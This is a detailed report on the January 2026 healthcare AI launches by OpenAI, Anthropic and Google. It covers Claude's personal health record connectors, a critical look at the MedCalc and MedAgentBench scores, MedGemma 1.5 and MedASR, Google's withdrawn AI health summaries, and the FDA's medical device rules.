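- HealthEx, a start-up that combines a person's medical records from different providers
- Function, the blood-testing company that also connects to ChatGPT Health
- Apple Health, on iPhones
- Health Connect, its equivalent on Android phones.

HealthEx and Function were available in beta on launch day. Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* reproduces Anthropic's 20 January post announcing that all four were in beta.

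Users turn on the HealthEx connection in Claude, verify their identity and sign in to their providers' patient portals. HealthEx then brings the records together (Kahn, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, 2026). It can draw on more than 50,000 provider organisations through FHIR links and TEFCA, a federal framework for exchanging health records, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Anthropic Partner to Bring Personal Health Records Directly to Claude* (2026).

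When a user asks a question, Claude requests only the kinds of record that seem relevant. Anthropic lists separate requests for medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunizations, conditions and care plans. This limits how much private information enters the conversation, but Claude can miss something important in a category it did not request. If a user asks why her cholesterol fell, the lab results will show the change, but the reason may be a statin in her medication list. Claude can offer to widen the search when it is unsure what is relevant.

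ChatGPT Health instead works from b.well's summary of the records, which makes it easier to connect a lab result with a prescription if the summary keeps both.

Anthropic said users had to opt in, could choose what to share and could disconnect at any time. It also said it did not use their health data to train models. As with ChatGPT Health, these protections were company promises, because Pro and Max users cannot get a business associate agreement (BAA). Anthropic warns users that it does not control the tools that outside developers offer through connectors.

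Anthropic said Claude would acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals, but at the launch event its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a story about diagnosis. *At JPM, Anthropic touts life-saving AI* (Buntz, 2026) recounts that his sister Daniela, another of the company's founders, had an infection while pregnant that her doctors thought was viral. She uploaded her data to Claude, which suggested that the infection was bacterial and might require antibiotics within 48 hours. Tests proved Claude right. Dario Amodei called this a second opinion and did not suggest replacing doctors. Anthropic chose to tell this single success, as OpenAI did with its story about Fidji Simo's antibiotic.

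### What MedCalc measures

To support the launch, Anthropic cited its own test results for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 61.3% on MedCalc and 92.3% on MedAgentBench. Buntz's launch-day article swapped the two scores, and the later one corrected them.

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests models on the calculations that doctors use to estimate risks, adjust doses and interpret lab results. It contains 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that requires one of 55 calculators. To answer, a model has to recall the formula, find the right values in the note and do the arithmetic.

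One of the calculations is LDL cholesterol, which laboratories often estimate from three other measurements:

**LDL = total cholesterol − HDL − (triglycerides ÷ 5)**

Suppose a note gives total cholesterol of 240 milligrams per decilitre, HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150. The answer is 240 − 50 − 30, or 160. The test allows a 5% margin for formulas like this, so any answer from 152 to 168 would pass. If the model used a triglyceride reading of 250 from an earlier visit, it would get 140 and fail, even though its formula and arithmetic were correct.

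Other calculators add up points. The HEART score, which doctors use to assess chest pain, gives points for age, test results and other risk factors. For these calculators, the answer must match the correct score exactly.

Opus 4.5's 61.3% looks like modest progress from the 50.9% scored by GPT-4, the best model in the original 2024 study, especially as Anthropic let Opus write and run Python code to do the arithmetic. But the test has serious problems. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found more than 20 errors in its calculators. One was a misspelled word that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it, so a model that calculated the score correctly would be marked wrong.

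Krohn-Grimberghe also tried giving models the formula along with the question, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe then used the stronger GPT-5.2 on the remaining questions and estimated a ceiling between 94.7% and 97.4%, assuming GPT-5.2 would also have solved everything GLM-4.6V got right. Most of the difficulty lies in remembering formulas, which doctors do not need to do because they use calculators.

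A score of 61.3% therefore does not mean that Claude would get four in ten calculations wrong in a hospital that gave it the formulas. It is also a poor measure of how well Claude finds the right value in a chart, which matters most in the biopsy example. Later studies, including *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), use a corrected version of the test, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

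### What MedAgentBench measures

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can carry out instructions in an EHR, which is closer to the office work that Anthropic was selling Claude to do. It uses a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles based on de-identified records of real Stanford patients. Two physicians wrote the 300 tasks. Half only require finding information, such as a patient's latest magnesium level. The other half also require changing the record, such as entering a blood pressure reading or ordering a test.

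In one task, the model must check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if it is low. The specified dose is 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below a threshold of 3.5, so if the latest reading is 3.2, the model has to find that reading and order 30 milliequivalents. It can exchange at most eight rounds of messages with the record system and gets only one attempt. Software then checks the contents of the order but does not carry it out.

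The best model in the original study was the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed every one-step task but only 23.33% of those that took three or more steps. Some models also failed for trivial reasons, such as answering in a full sentence when the test expected a number.

Anthropic's 92.3% for Opus 4.5 corresponds to about 277 of the 300 tasks, with 23 failures. The overall figure does not break down the failures by type of task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results imply that 90 of the tasks took three or more steps. If all 23 failures were among those 90, Opus 4.5 would have completed about 74% of them, still more than three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate.

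Some of the improvement may come from Anthropic's test set-up, which let Opus 4.5 reason at length and use tools through Claude's built-in system. Jiang and colleagues used a deliberately simple set-up. The set-up can make a considerable difference. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes a second version of MedAgentBench whose developers added a calculator and a memory that stores new instructions after each failure.

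The result is good evidence that Claude could follow short, clearly specified instructions in a record system. It is weaker evidence for prior authorization, because none of the task types involves deciding whether a patient meets an insurer's criteria. The instructions for the potassium task supply the threshold and the dose, while a payer's reviewer may have to interpret a vague rule using contradictory notes. Independent researchers tested AI agents on this kind of administrative work later in 2026.

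### Additions for drug research

Anthropic also expanded Claude for Life Sciences beyond laboratory research into clinical trials and regulatory paperwork. New connectors gave Claude access to trial enrolment data from the software company Medidata, the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, research papers awaiting peer review and databases of possible drugs and their targets. A sample skill drafted trial protocols, which are detailed plans for running a study. In a video demonstration that Kahn describes, Claude helped draft one for a hypothetical Parkinson's drug in about an hour instead of many days. Kauderer-Abrams said companies should treat such a protocol as a draft for their own experts and advised them "not to just let Claude run open-loop", meaning without human supervision.

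## Google's MedGemma 1.5 and MedASR, 13 January

On 13 January, Google released MedGemma 1.5 4B, an update to its image-and-text model of May 2025. The release was for software developers to build into their own products, and neither patients nor hospitals could use it as it was. The announcement, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026), also promoted MedASR, which turns doctors' dictation into text and which Google had released on 19 December.

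Both models are free for research and commercial use. Google's *Frequently asked questions* explains that they are open-weight but not open-source. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Google has not published all the code that produced them. Google also has no website for trying the models, so developers have to install them first.

### Small enough to run offline

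The "4B" stands for four billion weights. They take up 6.4 gigabytes of memory at full precision, or 3.4 if the developer rounds them more coarsely, which a good laptop can hold. The 27-billion-weight version of MedGemma 1, which Google still recommends for complex text, needs 46.4 gigabytes at full precision. These figures exclude the memory needed to process a patient's data, which is considerable for a large scan.

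Once downloaded, the model works without an internet connection, so a mobile clinic could use it where there is no signal. A hospital could run it on its own servers, and because no patient data would reach Google, it would not need a business associate agreement (BAA) with the company. The hospital would still have to protect the records itself.

A downloaded model also stays the same until the developer changes it, whereas a company can update an online model at any time. This matters to makers of regulated products, who have to control every change. Google directs developers who need none of these things to Gemini, its general model.

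### From a scan to an answer

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of cross-sections, called slices. MedGemma's image reader accepts only flat colour pictures, 896 pixels square, so software first converts the scan into a series of them. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 85 slices per question, set to save memory. If a scan has more, the software picks 85 at even intervals.

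A scan with 340 slices one millimetre apart would therefore lose three of every four. The 12-millimetre lung nodule in Anthropic's sample case would still appear in about three of the remaining slices, but a 3-millimetre nodule could fall between two of them and be missing from the model's input.

CT scanners measure density on a scale much finer than the 256 shades the image reader can distinguish. Google therefore used the picture's three colour channels for three density ranges. Red covers everything from air to bone, green covers soft tissue, and blue covers a narrow band that shows brain tissue and fresh bleeding. MRI has no fixed scale, so all three channels carry the same rescaled picture.

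The software numbers the slices and adds the patient's history and a question, such as whether the scan shows a haemorrhage. In Google's tests, the model answered yes or no for one condition at a time.

Tissue slides are too large to process whole at high magnification. The software finds the areas that contain tissue, cuts them into squares and passes up to 126 of them to the model, which writes a short diagnosis. If there are more than 126, the software picks them at random. If a slide yields 1,260 squares, the model receives a tenth of the tissue, and a small tumour could be in the rest.

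MedGemma 1.5 can compare an earlier chest X-ray with a later one. Google tested whether it could tell if each of five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, had improved, stayed stable or worsened. The model can also draw a box around a part of the anatomy.

MedGemma 1.5 can also read a photograph or PDF of a lab report and list each test's name, result and unit as structured data. If the woman with rising cholesterol had an old LDL result only as a PDF, a developer could use MedGemma to extract the number and other software to convert it to FHIR. The model can also answer questions about health records already in FHIR.

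### The scores, before and after

Golden and Mahvar's post gives most of the improvements as percentages, but they are differences in percentage points. An increase from 51% to 65% is 14 points, or a relative gain of 27%. The table lists point and relative gains separately, using the technical report's more precise scores where available.

| Task | Measure | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gain in points | Relative gain |
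|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on CT scans | Accuracy | 58.2 | 61.1 | 2.9 | 5% |
| Findings on MRI scans | Accuracy | 51.3 | 64.7 | 13.4 | 26% |
| Change between two chest X-rays | Accuracy | 61.1 | 65.7 | 4.6 | 8% |
| Locating anatomy on chest X-rays | Overlap with the correct box | 3.1 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 1,126% |
| Diagnosis from tissue slides | Overlap with the pathologist's wording | 2.2 | 49.4 | 47.2 | 2,145% |
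| Extracting lab results | F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong entries | 60 | 78 | 18 | 30% |
| Questions about health records | Accuracy | 67.6 | 89.6 | 22.0 | 33% |
| Exam-style medical questions | Accuracy | 64.4 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 7% |

The scan results are weaker than they look. Half the cases in each CT and MRI test had the condition and half did not, so tossing a coin would score 50%. MedGemma 1 was at about that level on MRI, and MedGemma 1.5 still got nearly four in ten CT questions wrong. Gemini 3 Pro, a far larger model, did no better, with 61.0% on CT and 55.5% on MRI. (The technical report's summary puts the MRI gain at 11 points, which does not match its own table.)

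The two very large relative gains mostly reflect how badly MedGemma 1 did at tasks it was not built for. On tissue slides, MedGemma 1.5 scored almost as high as PolyPath, a model designed for that task, which scored 49.8. But the measure counts shared wording, so a diagnosis that wrongly omitted the word "no" would lose very little. However, Google's researchers had found earlier that the measure agrees well with pathologists' ratings.

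The 22-point gain on health records comes from a test that uses invented patients. MedGemma 1.5, unlike MedGemma 1 4B, had trained on other questions from the same collection. On a separate test using real hospital discharge summaries, accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 80.4%, which is probably a better guide to the improvement a hospital would notice. Similarly, lab report scores rose on Google's three internal collections but stayed at 85 on the one public set, although that set has only 14 reports.

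MedGemma 1.5's score fell from 72.3 to 59.8 on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, and from 73.4% to 67.6% on questions about research abstracts. Sellergren and colleagues call the SLAKE drop minor and object that the test relies on matching words. But the drop is nearly as large as the gain on MRI, and the tissue slide score also relies on matching words.

The case for a specialized model is strongest for some ordinary two-dimensional images. MedGemma 1.5 graded diabetic eye disease from photographs with 76.8% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini did better on exam-style questions, scoring 95.1% to MedGemma's 69.1%.

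### MedASR and its word error rate

MedASR is about a fortieth of the size of MedGemma 1.5. Google trained it on roughly 5,000 hours of recordings, mainly of physicians dictating notes. The usual measure for such a model is the word error rate:

**Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken**

If a doctor dictates "Start metoprolol 25 milligrams twice daily for high blood pressure" and the software writes 50 instead of 25, the word error rate is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Leaving out "for" would also give 10%, although only the wrong dose could hurt the patient.

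Google compared MedASR with Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's general speech-to-text model. On 998 chest X-ray dictations from a public collection, MedASR's error rate was 5.2% and Whisper's was 12.5%. That is a difference of 7.3 percentage points, or 58% fewer errors. On Google's own recordings from several specialties, the rates were 5.2% and 28.2%, or 82% fewer errors. Wu, Variani and colleagues (2026), in *MedASR*, break the results down and add Gemini 2.5 Pro:

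| Test recordings | MedASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (public) | 5.2% | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Radiology (Google's) | 4.6% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Family medicine (Google's) | 5.8% | 14.6% | 32.5% |
| Internal medicine (Google's) | 8.7% | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| General and internal medicine (Google's) | 6.9% | 16.4% | 33.1% |

MedASR's figures all depend on an extra component, a small language model that favours likely sequences of words. A developer who installs only the basic model should expect an error rate on the public chest X-ray set of 6.6%, according to Google's *Model documentation*, or 6.0%, according to Wu and colleagues' later paper, rather than 5.2%. Both rates are slightly worse than Gemini's.

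MedASR's lead is much larger on Google's own recordings, which come from the same collection as its training data. No speaker appears in both the test and training sets, but the dictation style and recording conditions are probably similar. Recording length may also contribute, because Whisper processes audio 30 seconds at a time and can skip passages or repeat phrases on long recordings. One in ten of the internal medicine recordings in that collection lasts more than nine and a half minutes.

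MedASR avoids much of this by cutting the audio into 20-second pieces that overlap by two seconds. Where two pieces overlap, it averages its predictions, giving less weight to sounds near the edge of a piece, where it has less context. Wu and colleagues did not compare MedASR with the commercial dictation software that hospitals already buy, which would be a more useful test for a hospital choosing between them.

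The training recordings were all in English, mostly from people who grew up in the United States, and mostly made with good microphones. Google warns that MedASR may be less accurate for other speakers and in noisy rooms, and may get dates and newer drug names wrong. Google's reviewers checked 100 transcripts for dangerous mistakes, such as wrong doses, and judged the results acceptable under company policy. The documentation does not give the number of mistakes they found.

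On its *MedASR* overview page, Google previously recommended the model for both dictation and conversations between doctors and patients. It now recommends the model only for dictation. A developer who wants to compete with Abridge's or Ambience's note-writing software would therefore have more work than the January post implied.

### What the terms leave to the developer

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) do not forbid clinical use, which they define as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, including in research. Anyone who distributes the models or a product derived from them must seek authorization from the relevant health regulator where the law requires it, and must pass Google's restrictions on to the next user.

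Developers may not use the models in any way that could lead a regulator to regard Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google reasonably decides that this is likely, it can end the agreement, and the developer must then delete every copy. This is a serious commercial risk for a company whose product depends on MedGemma. The developer must also cover Google's costs if someone sues over an injury caused by the product.

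Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans the unlicensed practice of medicine and automated decisions that affect people's well-being in areas such as health care and insurance. An insurer would probably break this policy if it used MedGemma to approve requests with no human involved, a use that one of Anthropic's instruction files describes for Claude.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags lung nodules on CT scans. It cannot rely on Google's 61.1%, which is an average over several conditions in Google's own data. It would need to:

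- collect scans with confirmed findings and use some of them to train the model further
- test the result on separate scans from the kinds of hospital and patient it will serve
- obtain any authorization the regulator requires for that intended use
- have a radiologist check the output, and keep monitoring errors after the launch.

Google's post states that its benchmark scores do not imply that MedGemma is safe for any particular medical application.

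### The contest and other signs of uptake

Google launched the MedGemma Impact Challenge alongside the new model, with $100,000 in prizes for applications built on its medical models. The challenge drew 878 submissions, and Google named the winners on 26 March.

Several winning entries were for places with few doctors or poor internet access. According to Google's *Announcing the winners of the MedGemma Impact Challenge*, EpiCast turns West African health workers' notes in local languages into standard reports that could reveal an outbreak early. FieldScreen AI screens for tuberculosis using chest X-rays and the sound of a cough, and runs entirely on the health worker's device. Tracer compares what a doctor suspected with the test results and flags any mismatch. Second place went to Sunny, a private skin tracker. *Coming 2nd in a Kaggle Competition* describes how Bourke and his brother built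 it in Australia.

The entries show that small teams could build working software on the models within about two months. Google calls them prototypes that need more development and testing before use in patient care, so they are not evidence of such use.

Organisations that were already using the models provide better evidence. Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration used MedGemma to extract data from more than 30,000 lung cancer pathology reports to inform policy on surgery. In Malaysia, the company Qmed Asia built a chatbot that answers questions about the country's clinical guidelines. Google's *Real-world clinical applications* also lists an offline version for health workers in rural Uganda and an eye care project in India. Google selected all these examples. The Taiwanese and Malaysian projects work mainly with documents, so an expert can check an answer against the text.

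### The health answers Google withdrew from search

Google was already giving health information directly to the public through AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries. In early January, the Guardian reported that some of them were wrong or misleading. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. Doctors normally recommend the opposite, and specialists warned that following the advice might make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

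Other summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests with little context and no adjustment for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with liver disease might compare her results with those ranges, conclude that she was well and put off seeing a doctor.

On 11 January the Guardian reported that Google had removed its AI summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both were gone by the morning of 13 January, the day of the MedGemma launch. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information* notes that slightly different wording could still bring up a summary.

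Google told Gizmodo that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were accurate. It said its clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Google also said it works on broad improvements when summaries lack context, but it would not comment on individual removals.

The reply does not fully answer the complaint about liver tests, because a range can be correct for most adults and still mislead a particular patient. It also does not specifically address the advice on pancreatic cancer. However, the Guardian's examples cannot show how often the summaries are wrong. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a later study, which found that the cited sources did not support one in nine claims. The study covered searches in general,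 so the rate for health searches may differ, and a claim that its source does not support can still be true.

The issue was still a concern in November 2026, when Liver UK (2026) joined other British health charities, including Cancer Research UK and Macmillan, in an open letter to the UK's minister for AI. They asked the government to set safety standards for AI-generated health information and to monitor its effect on patients.

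## Patients, providers or developers: how the strategies differed

OpenAI and Anthropic each launched one set of tools for organisations and another for individuals, while Google released models for developers. The table lists these two sets of tools separately because different people pay for them and check the results.

| Product | Main user | Who pays | Data it uses | Typical output | Who checks it before anyone acts |
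|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Patients and other individuals | Subscribers; free users pay nothing | Linked medical records, lab tests and wellness apps | An explanation of a lab result | The user, and her doctor if she asks |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Clinicians, administrators and researchers | The hospital | Published research, the hospital's own policies, details that staff enter | An answer with sources, or a draft letter | The clinician or other staff member |
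| Claude for Healthcare, for organisations | Staff at providers and payers | The provider or payer | Medicare rules, medical codes, the provider registry, uploaded patient files | A draft authorization decision or appeal | The payer's reviewer or the provider's staff |
| Claude's personal record connections | Individuals in the US | Pro and Max subscribers | Linked medical records, lab tests and phone health data | A summary of a medical history | The user, and her doctor if she asks |
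| MedGemma 1.5 and MedASR | Software developers | Nobody for the models; developers cover their own computing | Scans, tissue slides, lab reports, health records, dictation | A finding, structured data or a transcript | The developer tests the model, then the product's user checks each result |

The last column matters most when the output is wrong. If Claude misreads the size of a lung nodule while drafting a decision on a biopsy, the payer's reviewer can correct it before the letter goes to the clinic. If ChatGPT Health misreads a cholesterol result, only the patient who asked about it is in a position to notice, and she asked because she wanted help understanding it. She may take the answer to her doctor, as OpenAI intends, but she could stop taking her statin before she does.

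Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review Claude's work on diagnosis, patient care and other healthcare decisions, according to *Anthropic Launches Claude for Healthcare as OpenAI Acquires Medical Data Startup*. OpenAI said that clinicians using its hospital product "stay in charge". Both companies therefore leave the checking to customers, and how well it is done depends on how much time their staff have.

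The products also differed in where people could use them. Only people in the US could link medical records to ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI was still working through local regulations before offering ChatGPT Health in the UK, according to Digital Health News' *Anthropic and Google follow OpenAI to launch healthcare AI* (2026). Google's models already had users in Taiwan and Malaysia.

### How far the usual summary holds

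Much of the coverage reduced the launches to a split between OpenAI, which focused on patients, and Anthropic, which focused on providers, payers and their paperwork. In *OpenAI and Anthropic double down on healthcare*, Padmanabhan (2026) described Anthropic as taking "the enterprise route" while OpenAI helped individuals.

OpenAI emphasized patients, introducing its patient product first and giving it a separate place in the ChatGPT menu. Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams told reporters that the company was concentrating on organisations.

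Dividing the companies by audience is a poor guide to what they offered. OpenAI announced its hospital product on 8 January, a day after ChatGPT Health, and included templates for prior authorization, the task most closely associated with Anthropic's launch. Anthropic announced four connections for individuals on 11 January, compared with three new databases for providers and payers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pushes into healthcare to help patients understand their medical records* (2026) presented the launch mainly as a product for patients, so its readers and Padmanabhan's could have formed opposite impressions of it.

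Anthropic's patient features were easier to get at first, but only for people who paid. Any US subscriber to Claude Pro or Max could link medical records on launch day, while OpenAI was admitting a small group from a waitlist that even users on ChatGPT's Free plan could join.

According to MedCity News' *Anthropic Follows OpenAI Into Healthcare*, OpenAI kept its patient and industry products separate, with different ways to get access, while Anthropic put tools for both groups on one platform. A patient's records in ChatGPT Health are therefore kept in a space with its own privacy rules. A nurse and a patient may both use Claude, with different connectors, and the nurse has to know whether her employer's plan includes a business associate agreement (BAA).

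All three companies offered something for developers. OpenAI's API already supplied the models behind Abridge's and Ambience's note-writing software, and one of Anthropic's two healthcare skills was for programmers working with FHIR. Google differed in letting developers download its models for free and run them on their own machines.

The summary also does not show which company had more hospital business. Banner Health had used Claude to build an internal system, BannerWise, and made it available to more than 55,000 employees in six states, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up*. That figure includes all employees with access, whether or not they used Claude. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for the eight institutions it had named.

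### Why each company chose its customers

According to *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars* in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI was stronger among consumers and Anthropic among businesses, so each approached health care through its existing customers.

Kahn reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Anthropic's consumer audience was thought to be far smaller. But several recent surveys had put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in market share among businesses. Anthropic had also been making versions of Claude for particular industries, including financial services, and health care was a natural next step.

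But neither figure measures revenue. ChatGPT's weekly users include people who pay nothing, and Kahn does not name the surveys or say whether they measured customers, usage or spending. A proper test would compare each company's consumer and business revenue, but neither company published that split with its health launch. The Batch's explanation is plausible but only partly tested.

The newsletter also leaves out half of OpenAI's launch, the product for hospitals. It mentions OpenAI for Healthcare only as the API underneath ChatGPT Health. If OpenAI had simply followed its strength among consumers, it would have had little reason to announce a hospital product a day after ChatGPT Health.

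PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Take Different Paths to Own Healthcare's AI Stack* offers a reason for OpenAI to serve both patients and hospitals. Patients and clinicians who get used to asking ChatGPT about health may make it easier for OpenAI to sell to hospitals. OpenAI's sales pitch fits this idea. The company said many clinicians were using their own AI tools because their employers had been slow to adopt any. Such a hospital could buy ChatGPT for Healthcare to replace unapproved use of a chatbot its staff already knew. OpenAI gave no sales figures showing how often this happened.

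Anthropic's choice also makes financial sense. The Batch puts US health spending at around $5 trillion a year, of which $1 trillion goes to administration. Software that cut administrative spending by 1% would save $10 billion a year, although its maker would collect only part of that. Draft paperwork is also easier to sell to a cautious hospital than medical advice, because an employee can check it against a file.

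Hospitals often buy software through a cloud provider they already use. Anthropic's Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Healthcare that Claude was the only major model available through all the major cloud providers. Microsoft, one of those providers, announced that its customers could use Claude's new healthcare features through its Foundry service.

Google's models are free, so its reasons for releasing them are less direct. Golden and Mahvar promote Google Cloud as the place to run MedGemma at a larger scale, and applications there gained full support for DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans. A company that builds a scan reader on MedGemma may then rent computing from Google for years, which is probably part of the business case, although Google did not describe it that way.

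### Whether the dates show a race

The three companies made their announcements within a week. An AI News article, which Tech Jack Solutions reposted under the title *AI medical diagnostics race intensifies*, argues that this "suggests competitive pressure rather than coincidental timing". Kahn also thought it was no coincidence that Anthropic announced its tools days after OpenAI.

However, companies that share a deadline can launch at about the same time without reacting to one another. The J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference, an annual meeting of health executives and investors, opened on Monday 12 January. Kahn also describes Anthropic's announcement as timed to the start of the conference.

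The conference explains the date of Anthropic's launch well. The company made its announcement on a Sunday, the day before the conference opened, and held a livestreamed event for health executives, *The Briefing*, that Monday. Registration for the event closed before the broadcast. Anthropic probably did not arrange all this in the four days after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health.

According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, told journalists before the launch that preparations had begun about two years earlier. OpenAI had also hired Nate Gross, a co-founder of the doctors' network Doximity, to lead its healthcare strategy. Anthropic had hired Kauderer-Abrams about six months before its launch and released Claude for Life Sciences in October. Its business associate agreement (BAA) could cover the Enterprise chatbot for customers who signed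 after 2 December.

So Anthropic did not build its product in response to ChatGPT Health. Even after two years of work on a product, a company may announce it early because it expects a rival to move, and both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have announced before everything was ready. OpenAI opened a waitlist and did not admit US adults in general until July. Anthropic announced its links to Apple Health and Health Connect more than a week before all of its personal connections were available. But a conference deadline could also explain this, and Kahn gives no evidence that either company changed its date because of the other.

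Later launches are better evidence of competition than the timing of the launches in that one week. Amazon introduced a health assistant on 22 January for members of One Medical, its chain of primary care clinics, and Microsoft announced Copilot Health on 12 March. The conference doesn't explain the timing of either launch, but both are consistent with large technology companies watching one another. Becker's Hospital Review lists both launches. The same article says three companies announced health products in less than a week and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as the January entrants, but by its own dates Amazon's launch came 15 days after OpenAI's.

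Google fits less well in this group of launches because one of its two models was already out. Some coverage missed this, including Radiology Business' *Google rolls out 2 new open access AI models*, which reported that Google had unveiled both MedGemma 1.5 and MedASR that week.

The evidence for an earlier MedASR release comes from several places:

- Google's model documentation gives 18 December 2025 as the date the company created the model.
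- Google's developer forum lists a thread called "Medasr model missing" with a date of 19 December, and one comparing MedASR with Whisper with a date of 5 January.
- Slator's *Google Launches MedASR, an Open Medical Speech-to-Text Model* places the release in late 2025.
- Golden and Mahvar's post of 13 January describes MedASR as "recently released".

The December thread is weak evidence on its own, since its title suggests that someone could not find the model. The January comparison is stronger, and together they leave little doubt that developers had MedASR before OpenAI launched anything. Only MedGemma 1.5 was new on 13 January. Google's announcement does not mention the conference or either rival, so there is little evidence that Google chose the date because of them.

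### Whether Google took part at all

Three days after the MedGemma post, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that Google was "notably absent" from the announcements. In *ChatGPT's AI Health-Care Push Has a Fatal Flaw*, Olson (2026) asks why a company with one of the most popular and capable chatbots would stay out of such a lucrative market. She suggests that Google knew from experience how badly such an effort could backfire.

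Digital Health News and AI News both counted Google as an entrant in the same week because of MedGemma 1.5. They and Olson disagree mostly over what counts as entering the market. Olson was writing about chatbots for patients and clinicians, and Google had not announced a health version of Gemini. The two outlets counted any new medical AI from a major developer. By that definition, Google had already entered by May 2025, when it released the first MedGemma models, and MedGemma 1.5 was an update.

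Olson's explanation for the absence has some support. According to Fierce Healthcare, Google once offered a personal health record service and closed it, as did Microsoft. Google had also just withdrawn AI summaries from two searches about liver tests. Releasing a model for developers carried less risk of another such episode, because Google's terms made the developer responsible for any product that reached patients.

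But Google still offered consumers health advice through the AI-written summaries it placed above the results of most health searches, which people could read without signing up or linking any records. Verily, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had also launched a consumer health assistant called Verily Me in late 2025. Google may have been wary of putting its own name on a medical chatbot, or it may have seen less need for one because it already reached the same people through search.

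Google entered the hospital market in November 2026 with a platform of AI agents for clinical and administrative work (Hughes, 2026, *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*). It also continued its developer line, releasing MedGemma 2 the following month (Hughes, 2026, *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*).

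## Why none of the products had medical device clearance

The FDA had not cleared any of the three companies' January products, but that does not mean the companies broke the law. Much health software is not a medical device. Some is, but the FDA considers the risk so low that it does not enforce its device rules. A company breaks the law only if its product is a device that needs FDA review and it sells the product without that review.

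Whether software needs medical device clearance can depend on the task, even within one product. ChatGPT Health could display a cholesterol result, explain it or suggest a drug, and the law treats those tasks differently.

### The legal test

By statute, a device is a product intended for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software function from that definition. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the text for four of them:

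- **Administration:** software for "administrative support of a health care facility", such as scheduling, billing, claims and checks on a patient's eligibility for benefits.
- **Wellness:** software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease.
- **Patient records:** the electronic equivalent of a paper chart, as long as its purpose is not to interpret the records for diagnosis or treatment.
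- **Test results:** software that stores, converts or displays lab results, with general background information, unless its purpose is to interpret or analyse them.

The fifth kind is clinical decision support, which informs medical decisions. It has the most detailed rules. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a lab instrument or sensor.
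2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Medical information can be hard to distinguish from a pattern of signals. A single blood glucose result from a lab is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern of signals, and software that analyses it cannot use the exemption. Three annual cholesterol tests would probably count as information, because each is a separate measurement.

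The requirement that users be health professionals matters most for the January launches. The FDA considers software a device if it gives patients or their caregivers recommendations about diagnosis or treatment. ChatGPT Health and Claude's personal record connections therefore could not rely on the exemption for clinical decision support, however good their explanations were.

### What the FDA changed on 6 January

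The day before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, the FDA published new guidance on clinical decision support and on wellness products. It reissued the clinical decision support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. Guidance describes how the agency interprets the law. It is not binding, but companies use it to predict what the FDA will enforce.

The main change concerned software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of several. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the previous guidance, from 2022, clearly treated such software as a device. The new version still does, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

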